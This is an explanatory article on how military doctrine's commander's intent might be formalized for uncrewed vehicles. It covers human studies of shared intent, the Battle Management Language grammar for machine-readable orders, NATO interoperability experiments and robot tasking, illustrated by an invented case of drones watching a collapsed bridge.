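# Formalizing commander's intent for autonomous and robotic systems

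## What commander's intent is and what a machine would need in order to follow it

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Armies that use it expect junior leaders who lose contact with headquarters, or meet something the planners did not foresee, to work out what the commander would still want and do it. The practice goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. For about three decades, researchers in command and control, artificial intelligence and robotics have tried to put the same guidance into a form that uncrewed systems can use. These systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no one aboard, controlled remotely by a person or by software.

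### Orders, tasks and purposes

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines an order as a spoken, written or signaled communication that conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate. Most orders assign tasks. A task is an activity for a particular unit, usually with a place and a time, such as watching a bridge until six. The purpose is the reason for the task. A Sri Lanka Navy planning manual treats every mission as tasks plus their purpose, but adds that lower tactical units may have only tasks. A single drone is among the lowest tactical units, so it might be given tasks without a purpose.

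The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over, for example that a convoy is across a river with its trucks intact. The U.S. Army has commanders describe an end state for any operation, while NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) reserves the term for the political-strategic level. The American usage is more convenient for small teams of vehicles.

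A constraint limits how a subordinate may do the job. Military planners use the word more strictly for something the unit must do. They call a prohibition a restraint, as in the definition on the Estonian terminology portal Sõnaveeb. Computer scientists tend to call both constraints, but the difference matters in software too. A program can detect a breach of a prohibition as soon as it happens, while a requirement with a deadline can go unmet until the deadline without being breached.

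Commander's intent has to be short. The U.S. Army considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to remember it easily. Besides purpose and end state, it may list key tasks, which the force as a whole must complete, whoever does them. NATO prescribes no format for a commander's initial intent, but requires it to cover at least the conditions and objectives the commander wants, whether the main activities run together or in sequence, which risks the commander will or won't accept, and how the operation serves the level above.

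Subordinates need to know the intent even when their tasks are clear, because every task rests on assumptions about the situation that orders rarely list. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* points out that one major change can make the mission, the scheme of maneuver and the tasks out of date together. Intent can change too, but it lasts longer. The U.S. Army illustrates this with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones, which made the plan for two coordinated assaults unworkable. The purpose, to create a buffer ahead of the 7th Army's landing from the sea, still applied. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, and German commanders badly overestimated their numbers. The case shows that subordinates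 who know the purpose can still serve it after their tasks become impossible, but it is poor evidence of how often such improvisation succeeds, because the Army picked an example that went well.

American doctrine on when to depart from an order is close to a procedure. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize that it no longer suits the situation. If time permits, they try to tell the commander what has changed and what they propose. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must act on their own, within the intent, and report when they can. Before acting, they weigh whether the new action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the force. A programmer could easily draw these steps as a flowchart, but every decision point ("no longer suits", "furthers the intent",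 "outweighs") requires a judgment that the manual leaves to a trained person.

A more mundane obstacle is that commanders often leave the purpose out. As Stewart recounts in *Mission Command* (2009), the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues sorted the contents of 35 intent statements from U.S. brigade and battalion exercises into seven components. Only eight of the statements gave the higher-level goals behind the mission. Klein suspected this was partly because nobody in the exercise was playing the division or corps whose goals the statements should have mentioned. Anti-goals, meaning outcomes to avoid, were the least common component, while more than a third of the content described the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere. Australian officers in a separate survey ranked purpose third among eight components, so they, at least, did not think it dispensable. But even a machine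 that reads real orders perfectly may have no purpose to fall back on if the commander has left it out.

### Why uncrewed systems raise the problem

Human subordinates need intent most when they are out of contact, and uncrewed systems lose contact easily because an enemy can jam their radio links and terrain can block them. Even while the links work, one operator may be directing too many vehicles to think through each one's surprises. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent into machine execution. The hardest problem is that a vehicle lacks the background knowledge that orders assume. The U.S. Army tells commanders to leave out of an order anything that standing procedures cover or that the force commonly understands. It relies on schooling, doctrine,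 a common professional language and shared experience to fill the gaps. Researchers call this body of unstated expectations implicit intent. An order that is well written for a captain therefore deliberately omits information a robot would need. A new vehicle has even less background knowledge than the junior or inexperienced subordinates who, Colonel Bernd Horn warns in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), may lack the training and knowledge to work this way.

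### The bridge and the ford

A small invented case makes the difficulty concrete, and it is simple enough to write out in each of the formal languages that researchers have proposed. An operator gives this order:

> Two drones and a ground robot will watch the bridge so that a supply convoy can cross safely by 06:00. They may not go north of the river.

At 05:10 the vehicles lose radio contact with the operator. One of the drones then finds that the bridge has collapsed and that there is a usable ford 3 km to the east.

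| Part of the order | In the example | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Watch the bridge | Still possible, now pointless |
| Purpose | Let the convoy cross safely | Stands |
| End state | Convoy across the river, intact, by 06:00 | Perhaps still within reach, by the ford |
| Requirement | Crossing complete by 06:00 | Stands |
| Prohibition | No vehicle of the team north of the river | Stands |

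The team could stay put and film the rubble until 06:00, which would follow the task exactly but help nobody. It could send both drones over the north bank to find the best route out of the ford, which would serve the purpose but break the one explicit prohibition. Or all three vehicles could move to the ford at once, but then the convoy, whose drivers have heard nothing, would arrive at a broken bridge that nobody is watching.

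The order also states its purpose only one level up, which leaves a gap the vehicles cannot fill, however capable they are. If the ford turned out to be impassable too, the right response would depend on who is waiting for the supplies and how long they can wait. The U.S. Army wants a statement of intent to give this broader purpose, beyond the "why" of the immediate mission. The operator in the example, like most of the commanders in Klein's sample, did not include it.

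### Four abilities

Acting well in this situation takes four abilities: parsing the order, judging whether the plan still serves the purpose, choosing a new plan within the limits, and recognizing when to stop or ask. A system can easily have some of these without the others. One that can only parse the order will watch the rubble. One that can also judge the plan will detect that something is wrong but keep hovering there because it can't choose a new plan. A system that can replan but can't recognize when to stop may direct a column of trucks into deep water. Engineers can build and test each ability separately, so a claim that a system "follows commander's intent" means little unless it specifies which of the four it covers.

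Parsing means turning the order into a structure that software can use, with every part in the right place. A parser can get even a two-sentence order wrong. The 06:00 deadline belongs to the convoy's crossing, and if the parser attaches it to the watching, the robot will leave at six whether or not the convoy has come. "They" refers to the three vehicles, and if the parser includes the convoy, the order forbids the crossing altogether. The words after "so that" need their own field, because a format with fields only for who, what, where and when will drop them. Human commanders can check how a subordinate has understood an order by asking for a plan back. Ulysses Grant did this in April 1864, when he gave William Sherman an objective, left the method to him and asked for his plan of operation. Sherman replied six days later and restated Grant's aim in his own words.

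Judging whether the plan still serves its purpose is hard because, in the example, no equipment has failed. The cameras work, the batteries are charged and the bridge site is in full view. A monitor that compares the vehicles' behavior with their task will report success until 06:00. To notice the problem, the software needs some record of the assumptions behind the task, namely that the convoy will use the bridge and that the bridge will carry it. It can then compare those assumptions with what the drone's camera shows. A team that reconsiders everything at each surprise makes the opposite error and will leave its post when it is most needed. Smoke near the bridge or a stalled car on it does not make the plan worthless.

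A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers the 3 km in a little over three minutes. A ground robot at a walking pace of 5 km/h needs 36 minutes, and at most 50 remain. The far end of the ford lies on the north bank, so the vehicles can observe it only from across the water. One workable plan is to send one drone to watch the ford and the other back toward the operator until the radio works again, while the robot stays at the bridge in case the convoy turns up there. This spreads the team thinner than the operator ordered. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much risk the operator would take with the convoy. NATO includes acceptable risk in its minimum content for intent, but this order omits it. The plan also gets harder if the vehicles have lost contact with one another as well as with the operator, since each must then estimate what the other two are doing.

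American doctrine favors acting over stopping to ask. Subordinates who are unsure whether to contact their commander first or seize a passing opportunity should act, provided they can do so within the intent. Applied literally, this rule means the vehicles should go ahead. But the U.S. Army wrote it for people whose judgment their commanders could test in training. The same manual also lists river crossings among the operations that may need tighter central control, though it expects initiative even there once the existing orders no longer make sense. The Sri Lankan manual has a stricter rule for the planning stage. If a directive is unclear, the commander should seek clarification and should not make assumptions about what it leaves out.

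These rules are easier to reconcile if one considers the consequences of getting each decision wrong. Moving a camera 3 km does little harm, and the drone can fly back. Sending loaded trucks into a ford because of an aerial picture could do serious harm and can't be reversed, and a ford that is "usable" for a ground robot may not be for a ten-ton truck. So a sensible team would move the camera on its own authority, leave the decision about the trucks to a person, and send the second drone back to find one. If the drone reaches nobody, the team still has to decide whether to signal the convoy to halt short of the bridge, which the order never mentioned but the operator would surely want. The U.S. Army's position is that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, so the operator will have to answer for whatever the vehicles decide between 05:10 and 06:00.

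## Stated and unstated intent between people

Armies have long depended on subordinates who know more than their orders contain. In a chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006), the Canadian defense scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann base their account of command and control on the understanding that commanders and subordinates share. They define command and control as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". They use "intent" to mean an aim together with everything it connotes. Explicit intent is the part a commander states in an order, a briefing or an answer to a question, and the rest is implicit. Common intent is the explicit intent that people share plus any shared implicit intent that is relevant to the operation.

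*Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) gives the example of an order to capture a hill. The unstated expectation might be to do it with minimal damage or using only the air force. These would be very different operations, but the wording of the order would be the same for both.

### Where implicit intent comes from

Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip and three widening layers of expectations below it. The personal layer comes from experience, such as having worked for a particular commander. The military layer comes from training, doctrine and tradition, and the cultural layer comes from a society's norms and morals. In Stouffer and Farley's volume, the psychologists David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski object that nobody has shown that the layers have these relative sizes, and that the layers overlap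 because armies grow out of cultures. They also warn that the reasoning becomes circular if common intent is defined as whatever well-coordinated units have, because it then cannot explain why those units are well coordinated.

The theory explains why some orders can be short. A military problem has endless solutions, but law, professional standards and ethics rule out most of them before the commander speaks. Subordinates who have absorbed those limits only need to be told the aim. Pigeau and McCann argue that the commander must also tell other subordinates what not to do, which takes far longer because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones.

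Colonel Bernd Horn, in the same volume as Bryant and colleagues, describes a short order that worked. In August 1994 the commander of the UN mission in Rwanda sent a Canadian platoon to a district with reports of mass killings. The platoon was told to reassure the population by its presence and to find out whether the reports were true. It had fewer than 40 soldiers, so it patrolled constantly to hide its size. Local commanders believed that at least a company had arrived, and villagers started to return. But an order can also be short because the intent has been lost. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Horn gave his battalion detailed orders, and months later he found that one platoon commander had passed them on as three lines: no idea what's happening, be ready to move, could be security tasks anywhere.

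Commanders seem to expect that they will need to explain their intent less over time. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior officers to graph the effort they would put into making their intent clear over a year-long operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and then a marked decline. Pigeau and McCann interpret the decline as growing confidence that subordinates understand the unstated part of the intent. The graphs record only the officers' own estimates, so they cannot show whether that confidence was justified.

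In *Mission Command: Elasticity, Equilibrium, Culture, and Intent* (2006), the defense scientist Keith Stewart argues that a force used to decentralized command can keep going when events make its explicit intent useless, because it can draw on shared knowledge and attitudes that its orders didn't call on. A force that runs on detailed instructions has little of that shared background and must wait for new orders. Stewart illustrates the argument with hypothetical curves and has no measurements, but it fits the team at the bridge, whose orders became obsolete just when it could not get new ones.

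In Pigeau and McCann's theory, subordinates need more than shared knowledge. They also need comparable reasoning ability, to find an acceptable solution quickly, and comparable commitment, because interpreting intent takes effort. Workers who "work to rule" over a grievance know what their employer wants but do only what the rules require. A program that carries out its task list to the letter behaves much the same way. Pigeau and McCann remark that complete common intent would require a unit of clones of the commander. Being identical may help drones predict each other's moves, but it gives them nothing in common with the operator.

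The theory is about people, and its creators might resist extending it to machines. Their *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002) asserts that only humans command. It warns that an automated system given authority cannot accept responsibility, while the human commander remains responsible but has less authority. This is an objection to handing over decisions, and it would hold even if a machine understood the commander perfectly.

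### How often subordinates get it right

Shattuck and Woods, in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, describe a commander as a remote supervisor and subordinates as local actors. The supervisor's plans are often underspecified, so local actors have to adapt them using what they understand of the supervisor's goals. Local actors with too little freedom are stuck with a plan that no longer fits, but too much freedom can destroy coordination. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders a target, a route and a deadline, and told them not to ask for more. At one point an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

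Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point, tested how well local actors make these adaptations. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armored, one mechanized infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders per battalion then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back. They believed the exercise was practice in writing orders.

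Shattuck then disrupted the plans with two situation reports tailored to each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer complete their mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander predicted what the company commanders should do and later compared their answers with the prediction.

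Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 percent. Shattuck discounted three of these because the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by accident. He discounted three more because they differed substantially from the prediction, although the battalion commander had accepted them as broadly correct. That left 11 matches, or 34 percent, the figure Shattuck and Woods report.

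These officers belonged to the same army and had just briefed their plans back to their commander, but the briefings evidently revealed little about what they would do when the plan failed. The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. This is some evidence against the idea that personal experience builds implicit intent, though a sample of 16 could easily be too small to show a moderate effect.

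The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They went back to the intent statement and planned to coordinate with their neighbors before moving. Those who missed it generally did not refer to the statement. One ordered a move there was no time to complete, which would have exposed the company's flank. Some refused to act without more information, and others had the relevant reports but ignored them. Several kept to their assigned mission while a major event next to them threatened the battalion's larger goal. A few pairs of commanders defined doctrinal terms differently, and a disagreement over the meaning of "delay" can be enough to cause a wrong decision.

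### Solving a problem or bounding it

Stewart's 2009 review questions how Shattuck scored the answers. It uses a distinction from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes between problem-solving orders, which guide subordinates to a particular solution, and problem-bounding orders, which set limits within which subordinates find their own. Problem-bounding orders are usually much less detailed, often by a factor of three. Shattuck's method treated the battalion commander's prediction as the correct solution. But commanders accepted three answers that differed from their predictions, possibly because these also lay within their intent. Counting them raises the result to 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 rejected answers might also have fallen within the commanders' limits, but nobody asked about that separately.

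The distinction matters for testing machines. Suppose the operator at the bridge says afterwards that they would have sent both drones to the ford, but the team sent one there and the other back to look for a person. The team would fail a test of whether it found the operator's solution, but on the same flight log it might pass a test of whether it stayed within the operator's limits.

Stewart thinks American practice leans toward problem-solving orders, partly because so few of Klein's 35 intent statements gave a higher-level purpose. Klein also looked for six other components: the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, its rationale, key decisions, outcomes to avoid, and constraints. All but one of the statements described a desired outcome. Stewart suggests that commanders may omit the wider purpose when their subordinates have so little freedom that knowing it would hardly affect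 what they do.

A survey by A. D. Firth, which Stewart also cites, supports the same conclusion. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers what mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Only 40 percent of the Americans chose intent, and the rest split about evenly between task and purpose. Stewart rightly calls the evidence inconclusive, because Klein examined what Americans wrote, while officers in the British and Australian studies said what they thought intent should contain.

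Some officers doubt that a separate intent statement is worthwhile. In *Commander's Intent Redux*, Lieutenant-Colonel Matthew Rolls of the Canadian Army argues for removing it from operation orders because saying what a unit must do and why should be simple. Software could still use such orders, provided they included the reason for the task.

### Measuring shared intent

To tell whether a team shares its commander's intent, a researcher needs evidence of what people leave unstated. Farrell tried four measures at once during Multinational Experiment 3, a two-week exercise in February 2004. About 64 staff in several countries took part in the exercise, planning a campaign over a computer network.

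Observers noted body language during the commander's briefings but learned little from it, because the staff were watching one-way presentations on their screens. There were many interventions to get the planning back on track. Farrell took these as a sign of low common intent but could not tell whether they were its cause or its result. Staff groups also rated how well one another's actions fitted their own intent and the commander's. The command group often gave high marks, while the operations staff often scored their colleagues at 50 percent or lower. The staff also answered 24 true-or-false questions written with the commander's help and got about 70 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The general view was that the questions did not probe implicit intent enough.

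Farrell concluded that common intent was between low and medium, using rating thresholds that Farrell describes as arbitrary. The headquarters never produced its final tasking order, which fits a low score. But it was also using a new planning method with too little training, which alone could explain the failure.

Bryant and colleagues found no established way to measure common intent. They suggest adapting techniques from research on teams, such as mapping how each member thinks the parts of a task relate and comparing the maps. Shattuck's approach seems the most useful for uncrewed systems, because the researcher gives a subordinate an order, makes the order fail and records what happens next. This requires an agreed rule for which responses count as correct, but no access to anyone's thoughts.

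### What a notation leaves out

A formal notation records explicit intent. The left-hand column below contains everything in the bridge order that a notation could capture directly. The other columns list some of what a trained officer would add and where each addition would come from.

| In the order | What a trained officer would add | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the bridge | Report at once if it can't carry trucks; stop watching if that no longer helps the convoy | Military training |
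| So that a supply convoy can cross safely | Another crossing would do, once someone has checked its depth, current and bed | Military training |
| By 06:00 | Whether a late convoy is better than a risky crossing | Knowing this operator and who needs the supplies |
| No vehicle of the team north of the river | The ban still holds when the radio is dead | Military training |
| Nothing | Warn the convoy if the bridge is down | Military training |
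| Nothing | Keep the robot clear of villagers using the ford | Law and ordinary morality |

Formalization would remove some of the causes of failure that Shattuck found. Software can consult the intent statement every time, calculate whether a move will finish before the enemy arrives, and use one definition of "delay" throughout a force. It can also pass an order through four levels of command without shrinking it to three lines. But a program by default adheres rigidly to its assigned task, and the entries missing from the table still need a source.

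Engineers can write down the unstated expectations they foresee, such as warning the convoy, and formal models of end states can record some preferences, such as how to trade delay against risk. But the list could go on for pages. Any officer would know without being told that the team must not broadcast the convoy's position to everyone in the valley, and the engineers might never think to include that rule.

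A system could instead learn implicit intent from examples of orders, disruptions and officers' responses. Good examples take a lot of work to produce. Shattuck's 32 took four battalions two weeks of preparation. What the system learned would also depend on which responses were treated as correct. If it were trained only on the commander's own solution, it would learn to imitate one person's plan. Training on every response the commander would accept should leave it more freedom.

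The remaining option is to give vehicles only tasks that need very little implicit intent. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory later graded robot behaviors partly by how much unstated knowledge they require, which helps to identify such tasks. A vehicle limited to these tasks has to stop and wait for instructions whenever its orders don't cover what to do next. That may delay a routine survey by an hour, but at the bridge it would mean that nobody warned the convoy.

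## Battle Management Language: orders written for machines

Armies first needed machine-readable orders for training. From the 1980s, a headquarters could practice on its real command system while a combat simulation took the place of troops. The two systems could not read each other's output, so people called pucksters retyped orders into the simulation and typed the results back into the command system. Pullen, Khimeche and colleagues recount in *Coalition C2-Simulation History and Status* that pucksters became a major expense in large exercises, and that a careless or ill-informed one made the exercise worse.

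Officers write orders in free text that is too ambiguous for software to interpret. In 1995, the U.S. research agency DARPA tried a formal language, the Command and Control Simulation Interface Language. Pullen judges in *C-BML History and Standards* that it conveyed orders reasonably well but was too complex to appeal to soldiers. The next attempt, the U.S. Army's Battle Management Language (BML), stayed closer to the vocabulary soldiers already used. Its developers worked through more than 70 doctrinal manuals and had a prototype for battalion operations orders by 2003, according to Pullen, Carey and colleagues (2008) in *NATO MSG-048 Coalition Battle Management Initial Demonstration Lessons Learned and Way Forward*.

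Battle Management Language (BML) now refers to a family of formal languages for orders, requests and reports. After meeting at a conference in 2005, French and American teams used BML to connect their systems, and other NATO members soon joined them. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) began work on a shared version, Coalition BML, in 2006 and approved it in 2014. Its successor, C2SIM, dates from 2020. From early on, the U.S. Army's developers wanted one language for people, simulations and future robotic forces.

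### From five Ws to a grammar

The Army's developers described each task by who, what, where, when and why. These five Ws work well for people but are too coarse for a program. *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language* (Heffner and Gupton, 2013) lists the parties that "who" can refer to, among them the unit giving the task, the unit receiving it, a unit it supports and the target. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) gives two possible meanings of "where": the unit's location and the location of the action.

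In 2006 Ulrich Schade, a computational linguist at the German research institute FGAN, and Michael Hieb of George Mason University published a grammar that removes much of this ambiguity. Its basic rule for an order (OB) is:

```
OB → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected|Action) Where
     Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*
```

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. "Affected" is whoever the task is done to, such as the enemy in an ambush, and "Action" is another activity that the task affects. The label is a unique name that lets other orders refer to this one. Modifiers describe the manner, for example "cautiously", and an order can have any number of them. The end time is optional.

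Which slots an order needs depends on its verb, so the grammar has a separate rule for each of 65 verbs. The verbs come from JC3IEDM, a data model that NATO members' command systems use to exchange information. Linguists call the set of slots that a verb requires or allows its frame. Four of the frames show how much they differ:

| Verb | Who or what it acts on | Where | End time |
|---|---|---|---|
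| Advance | Nothing | A route | Optional |
| Ambush | An affected party | A location | Optional |
| Assist | Another action | A location | Optional |
| Rest | Nothing | A location | Required |

With these frames, software can reject an order that specifies no target for an ambush, or no end for a rest, before anyone receives it. Schade's institute built an editor that does this. The user writes the order with menus and a map, and the editor checks it against the grammar and requires the user to fill in anything missing.

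The grammar is context-free. De Reus, de Krom and colleagues (2008), including Schade, defend this choice in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*. A formal grammar has words, labels for groups of words, a starting label, and rules for replacing labels. In a context-free grammar, a rule can replace a label with any string of words and labels. In a regular grammar, which is more restricted, a rule can replace a label only with one word, or one word followed by one label.

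A context-free grammar can use the rule "Order → Task Where When" to split the order "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible" into three meaningful pieces. A regular grammar has to go through the order word by word, with rules such as "Order → advance X1", "X1 → to X2" and "X2 → area X3", where the labels X1, X2 and X3 have no meaning. A simulator or robot needs "to area Alpha" as one piece labeled as the destination, so that it can pass that piece to its movement routine.

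Tolk and two colleagues had taken the opposite view in 2007. The disagreement seems to be more about convenience than about which orders can be written. The basic rule doesn't nest phrases inside phrases without limit, so a regular grammar could probably accept the same sentences, but the software would then need more processing to determine what each part means.

### A line from a brigade order

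De Reus and colleagues give this order to a Dutch brigade:

```
advance MND-West M_BDE13(NL) along DUCK start at Phase1A label_3_11;
```

The verb "advance" determines which frame the parser uses. The next item must be the tasker, here the Multinational Division West, followed by the taskee, the 13th Netherlands Mechanized Brigade. An advance also needs a route, here "along DUCK". The start is tied to a phase of the operation rather than to a clock time. The end time is optional and is omitted here, and the line ends with its label. Another program then converts each piece into tagged text for the simulator, putting the brigade's name under a tag for the taskee.

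The order has no Why. De Reus and colleagues left it out to keep the example clear, although the rule for "advance" does not make it optional. Heffner and Gupton omit the Why from a sample task for the same reason. Pullen, Carey and colleagues do include one in an example that tells a cavalry unit to pursue the enemy toward a point Z "in order to destroy" it. But this reason is only the next step in the fight, so if the enemy escapes over a border, the cavalry still does not know what destroying the enemy was meant to achieve.

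The standard's developers were unsure whether it needed to include purposes. Heffner and Gupton observe that officers generally write commander's intent and rules of engagement as free text, and they find no clear answer to whether current simulations require either as input. A simulation can perhaps work without them because the people running the exercise can step in when a simulated unit does something senseless, but nobody can step in for a vehicle that has lost its radio link.

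### The bridge order in BML

The order to watch the bridge could look like this in the style of Schade and Hieb's grammar, with invented verbs and names:

```
observe Operator Team1 Bridge1 at River_Site start at now
        in order to enable Crossing1 label_1;
avoid   Operator Team1 North_Bank start at now label_2;
```

"Crossing1" is the label of the convoy's task, which has the 06:00 deadline. But this works only if the convoy's headquarters has issued its order in the same language and the team has a copy.

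The basic rule has no slot for a prohibition. The second line therefore states it as a task to avoid something, as Tolk and colleagues advise for giving systems constraints such as "do not cross phase line alpha." The line lacks a Why because the operator never gave one, but the reason could matter a good deal. If the north bank is mined, a drone can still fly over it, but if it belongs to a neutral country, the drone must stay out of its airspace.

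A vehicle can work out from these two lines who commands it, what to watch, when to begin and which activity its watch supports. It can check its position against the river and turn back before it goes too far. If it receives a report that Crossing1 is complete, it can reasonably conclude that the watch is over.

It cannot work out what to do when the bridge collapses. "Enable" is only a word in the vocabulary, and neither line includes the fact that trucks need something to drive on. A vehicle could draw that conclusion if it also had an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in its world and how they relate. *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) describes SISO's plan to produce one as the third phase of Coalition BML, after a data model and a grammar. With the ontology, the drone might be able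 to infer that the convoy can't cross at Bridge1. But if the convoy's task specifies Bridge1 as the crossing, a literal reader would treat using the ford as a departure from the order, even though any officer would see it as a way to carry out the order.

So BML provides the first of the four abilities that the bridge case requires, parsing, and does it well. Schade and Hieb later added rules for intent, but the NATO experiments and most robot trials used the language mainly for tasks and reports.

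### What a robot needs besides the order

Tolk and colleagues make the more basic objection that the detail an order needs depends on whether its recipient can plan. A recipient that can plan may need only a single term such as "seize" and can decide how to do it, while a robot that can't plan needs every action broken down into tasks it can execute directly. They want one language to accommodate both, so the same order may take one line for a captain and several pages for such a robot.

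They also propose letting an order refer to a decision matrix, a table of entries of the form "when in process i and event j occurs, perform process k". In their example, a unit is answering a call for artillery fire when a second call arrives. Following the matrix, the unit checks which call has priority and answers that one first. Officers already know such rules from doctrine, and programmers build their own versions into each simulation. The matrix would put the rules in one place, and engineers could use it to generate the control logic for different systems or check the logic of an existing one.

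For the team at the bridge, part of a matrix might read:

| While the team is | If this happens | It should |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the bridge | A car stalls on the bridge | Keep watching and report it |
| Watching the bridge | Radio contact fails | Keep watching |
| Watching the bridge | The bridge collapses | Search the south bank for another crossing |
| Searching the south bank | It finds a usable ford | Watch the ford and send one drone to find the operator |

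This would have saved the team from filming rubble until six. It also records some implicit intent, since an officer can fill in the third row in advance without explaining the reasoning behind it. But somebody still has to foresee each event, and a matrix with only 10 processes and 20 events has 200 cells. Those 20 events can also occur in 190 pairs. For example, a stalled car is easy to deal with while the radio works, but harder if the radio has failed too, because the first row assumes that the team can report. The software would also need a test for "usable".

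Tolk and colleagues recognize that agreeing on terms is not enough for this kind of judgment. In their example, two systems share the term "successful breakthrough", but one measures it by the forces left in the objective area and the other by the ratio of combat power at the end of the battle. They conclude that an order must include the formula as well as the term. "Safely" in the bridge order would also need a formula, because one vehicle might classify a crossing as safe if no truck is lost, and another only if no truck comes under fire.

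Field reports raise a related problem. A message such as "approximately 10 to 12 soldiers, likely hostile" is vague, and making it precise would falsify it. Tolk and colleagues want the language to represent the vagueness unambiguously, but they admit that researchers have not solved the problem.

### The NATO experiments

NATO tested BML through working groups under its Modelling and Simulation Group. The first, MSG-048, ran from 2006 to 2009 under French and American leadership. At a conference in Florida in November 2007, it connected eight software systems, including three command systems and three simulations, from six nations (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United States). In the scenario, a brigade commander had to secure an airport and was choosing between a Dutch and a Norwegian battalion for part of the job. Each battalion wrote its own plan, and the simulations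 were to show how the plans would turn out.

The teams built this in about six months, and orders from each command system reached a simulation, though getting them into BML took some human help. The Dutch command system held its plan as free text and a map overlay, and no program could extract complete orders from either. The engineers loaded the tasks from the overlay into Schade's editor as incomplete orders and had the commander assign a unit to each task. This was less work than retyping an entire plan.

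The Norwegian plan, which army officers had written in the normal way, exposed gaps in the language. It told units to "be prepared to support unit x" on order, a task that might never happen. Units could change their parent organization during the battle, and fire coordination lines could take effect and lapse. The simulations sent no reports back through BML, so one task could not start automatically when another finished. The engineers found these parts of the plan, which gave subordinates flexibility, the hardest to encode.

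The receiving simulations accepted different kinds of orders. Spain's SIMBAD accepts only elementary actions such as "move" and "engage", so larger tasks had to be broken down for it, as they did for Tolk's robot without planning ability. The Spanish team wrote a gateway program to do this. Given an order to seize an area code-named Hades 1, the program calculated the shortest route there, looked for enemy units within a set range of that route, and added a stop to fire on each. The result was three actions: move along one path, engage an enemy unit, and move along a second path. France's SCIPIO followed French doctrine and had no exact equivalent of the scenario's "march" order, so military experts mapped that order onto a sequence of French tasks.

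SIMBAD's rule for "seize" is reasonable, but it settles a question that a commander might care about. An officer given the same order could decide whether to slip past the enemy and save ammunition for the objective. In this demonstration, the gateway's developers had made that decision in advance for every seizure, and the commander could not have learned this from the BML order.

In 2009, MSG-048 ended with a week of experiments in Virginia that connected six command systems and five simulations. All of them eventually worked together, although some capabilities became usable only on the last day. Officers from outside the development team agreed that the approach deserved more work.

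Its successor, MSG-085, held its final demonstration at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in December 2013, with personnel from nine nations. This time the systems mostly worked as soon as the teams connected them. The main problem was that three different formats were in use, because the Coalition BML standard had taken so long that some nations had kept an older format and others had modified it. The formats had much the same meaning, so engineers at George Mason University built a server that translated orders from one to another. Their first version was too slow, and the Swedish company Saab helped them make it more than ten times faster. Saab's command system also replaced an American one that the organizers could not use for security reasons.

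Pullen, whose university built much of the server software, concludes that the technology was ready for tests in real operations. The NATO demonstrations show that one format can carry orders between many nations' systems, which previously needed a custom interface for each pair. They are weaker evidence about intent, because they mainly tested whether orders got through and whether planners found the simulations useful. Shattuck's experiment with company commanders, by contrast, measured what subordinates did after their plan failed.

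### Orders for real robots

German researchers took up the robotic part of the plan. *Securing area with robots under BML control* (Remmersmann and Schade, 2012) describes a system in which one person gives a group of robots high-level tasks in BML. Software breaks each task into simple ones, such as driving to a point or photographing an object, then schedules them and divides them among the robots. Remmersmann, Tiderko and colleagues (2013) applied the approach to a mixed group of aircraft and ground vehicles. They combined the robots' position, detection and task reports so that a single user would not be overwhelmed by detail.

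This is one answer to Tolk's objection. The human's order can stay short because a planning program breaks it down for the robots. This works as long as the planner can break down the task. Securing an area is a convenient case because how to divide the ground among robots depends little on why someone wants it secured.

Robots also needed messages that simulated troops did not. Remmersmann, Schade and colleagues (2015) used robots with interchangeable equipment, so users needed a way to find out what each one was carrying. They added reports for this, and for pictures, video and sensor readings such as temperature and gas concentration. Remmersmann, Trautwein and colleagues (2016) gave robots a standard way to request permission for certain tasks through BML, though a robot can use it only while its radio is working.

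Some of the same researchers ran a large field experiment with six ground and air vehicles. Langerwisch, Wittmann and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous teams of unmanned ground and aerial robots for reconnaissance and surveillance* that the robot team could detect pedestrians and vehicles. The experiment tested the robots' sensors and cooperation more than their ability to interpret orders.

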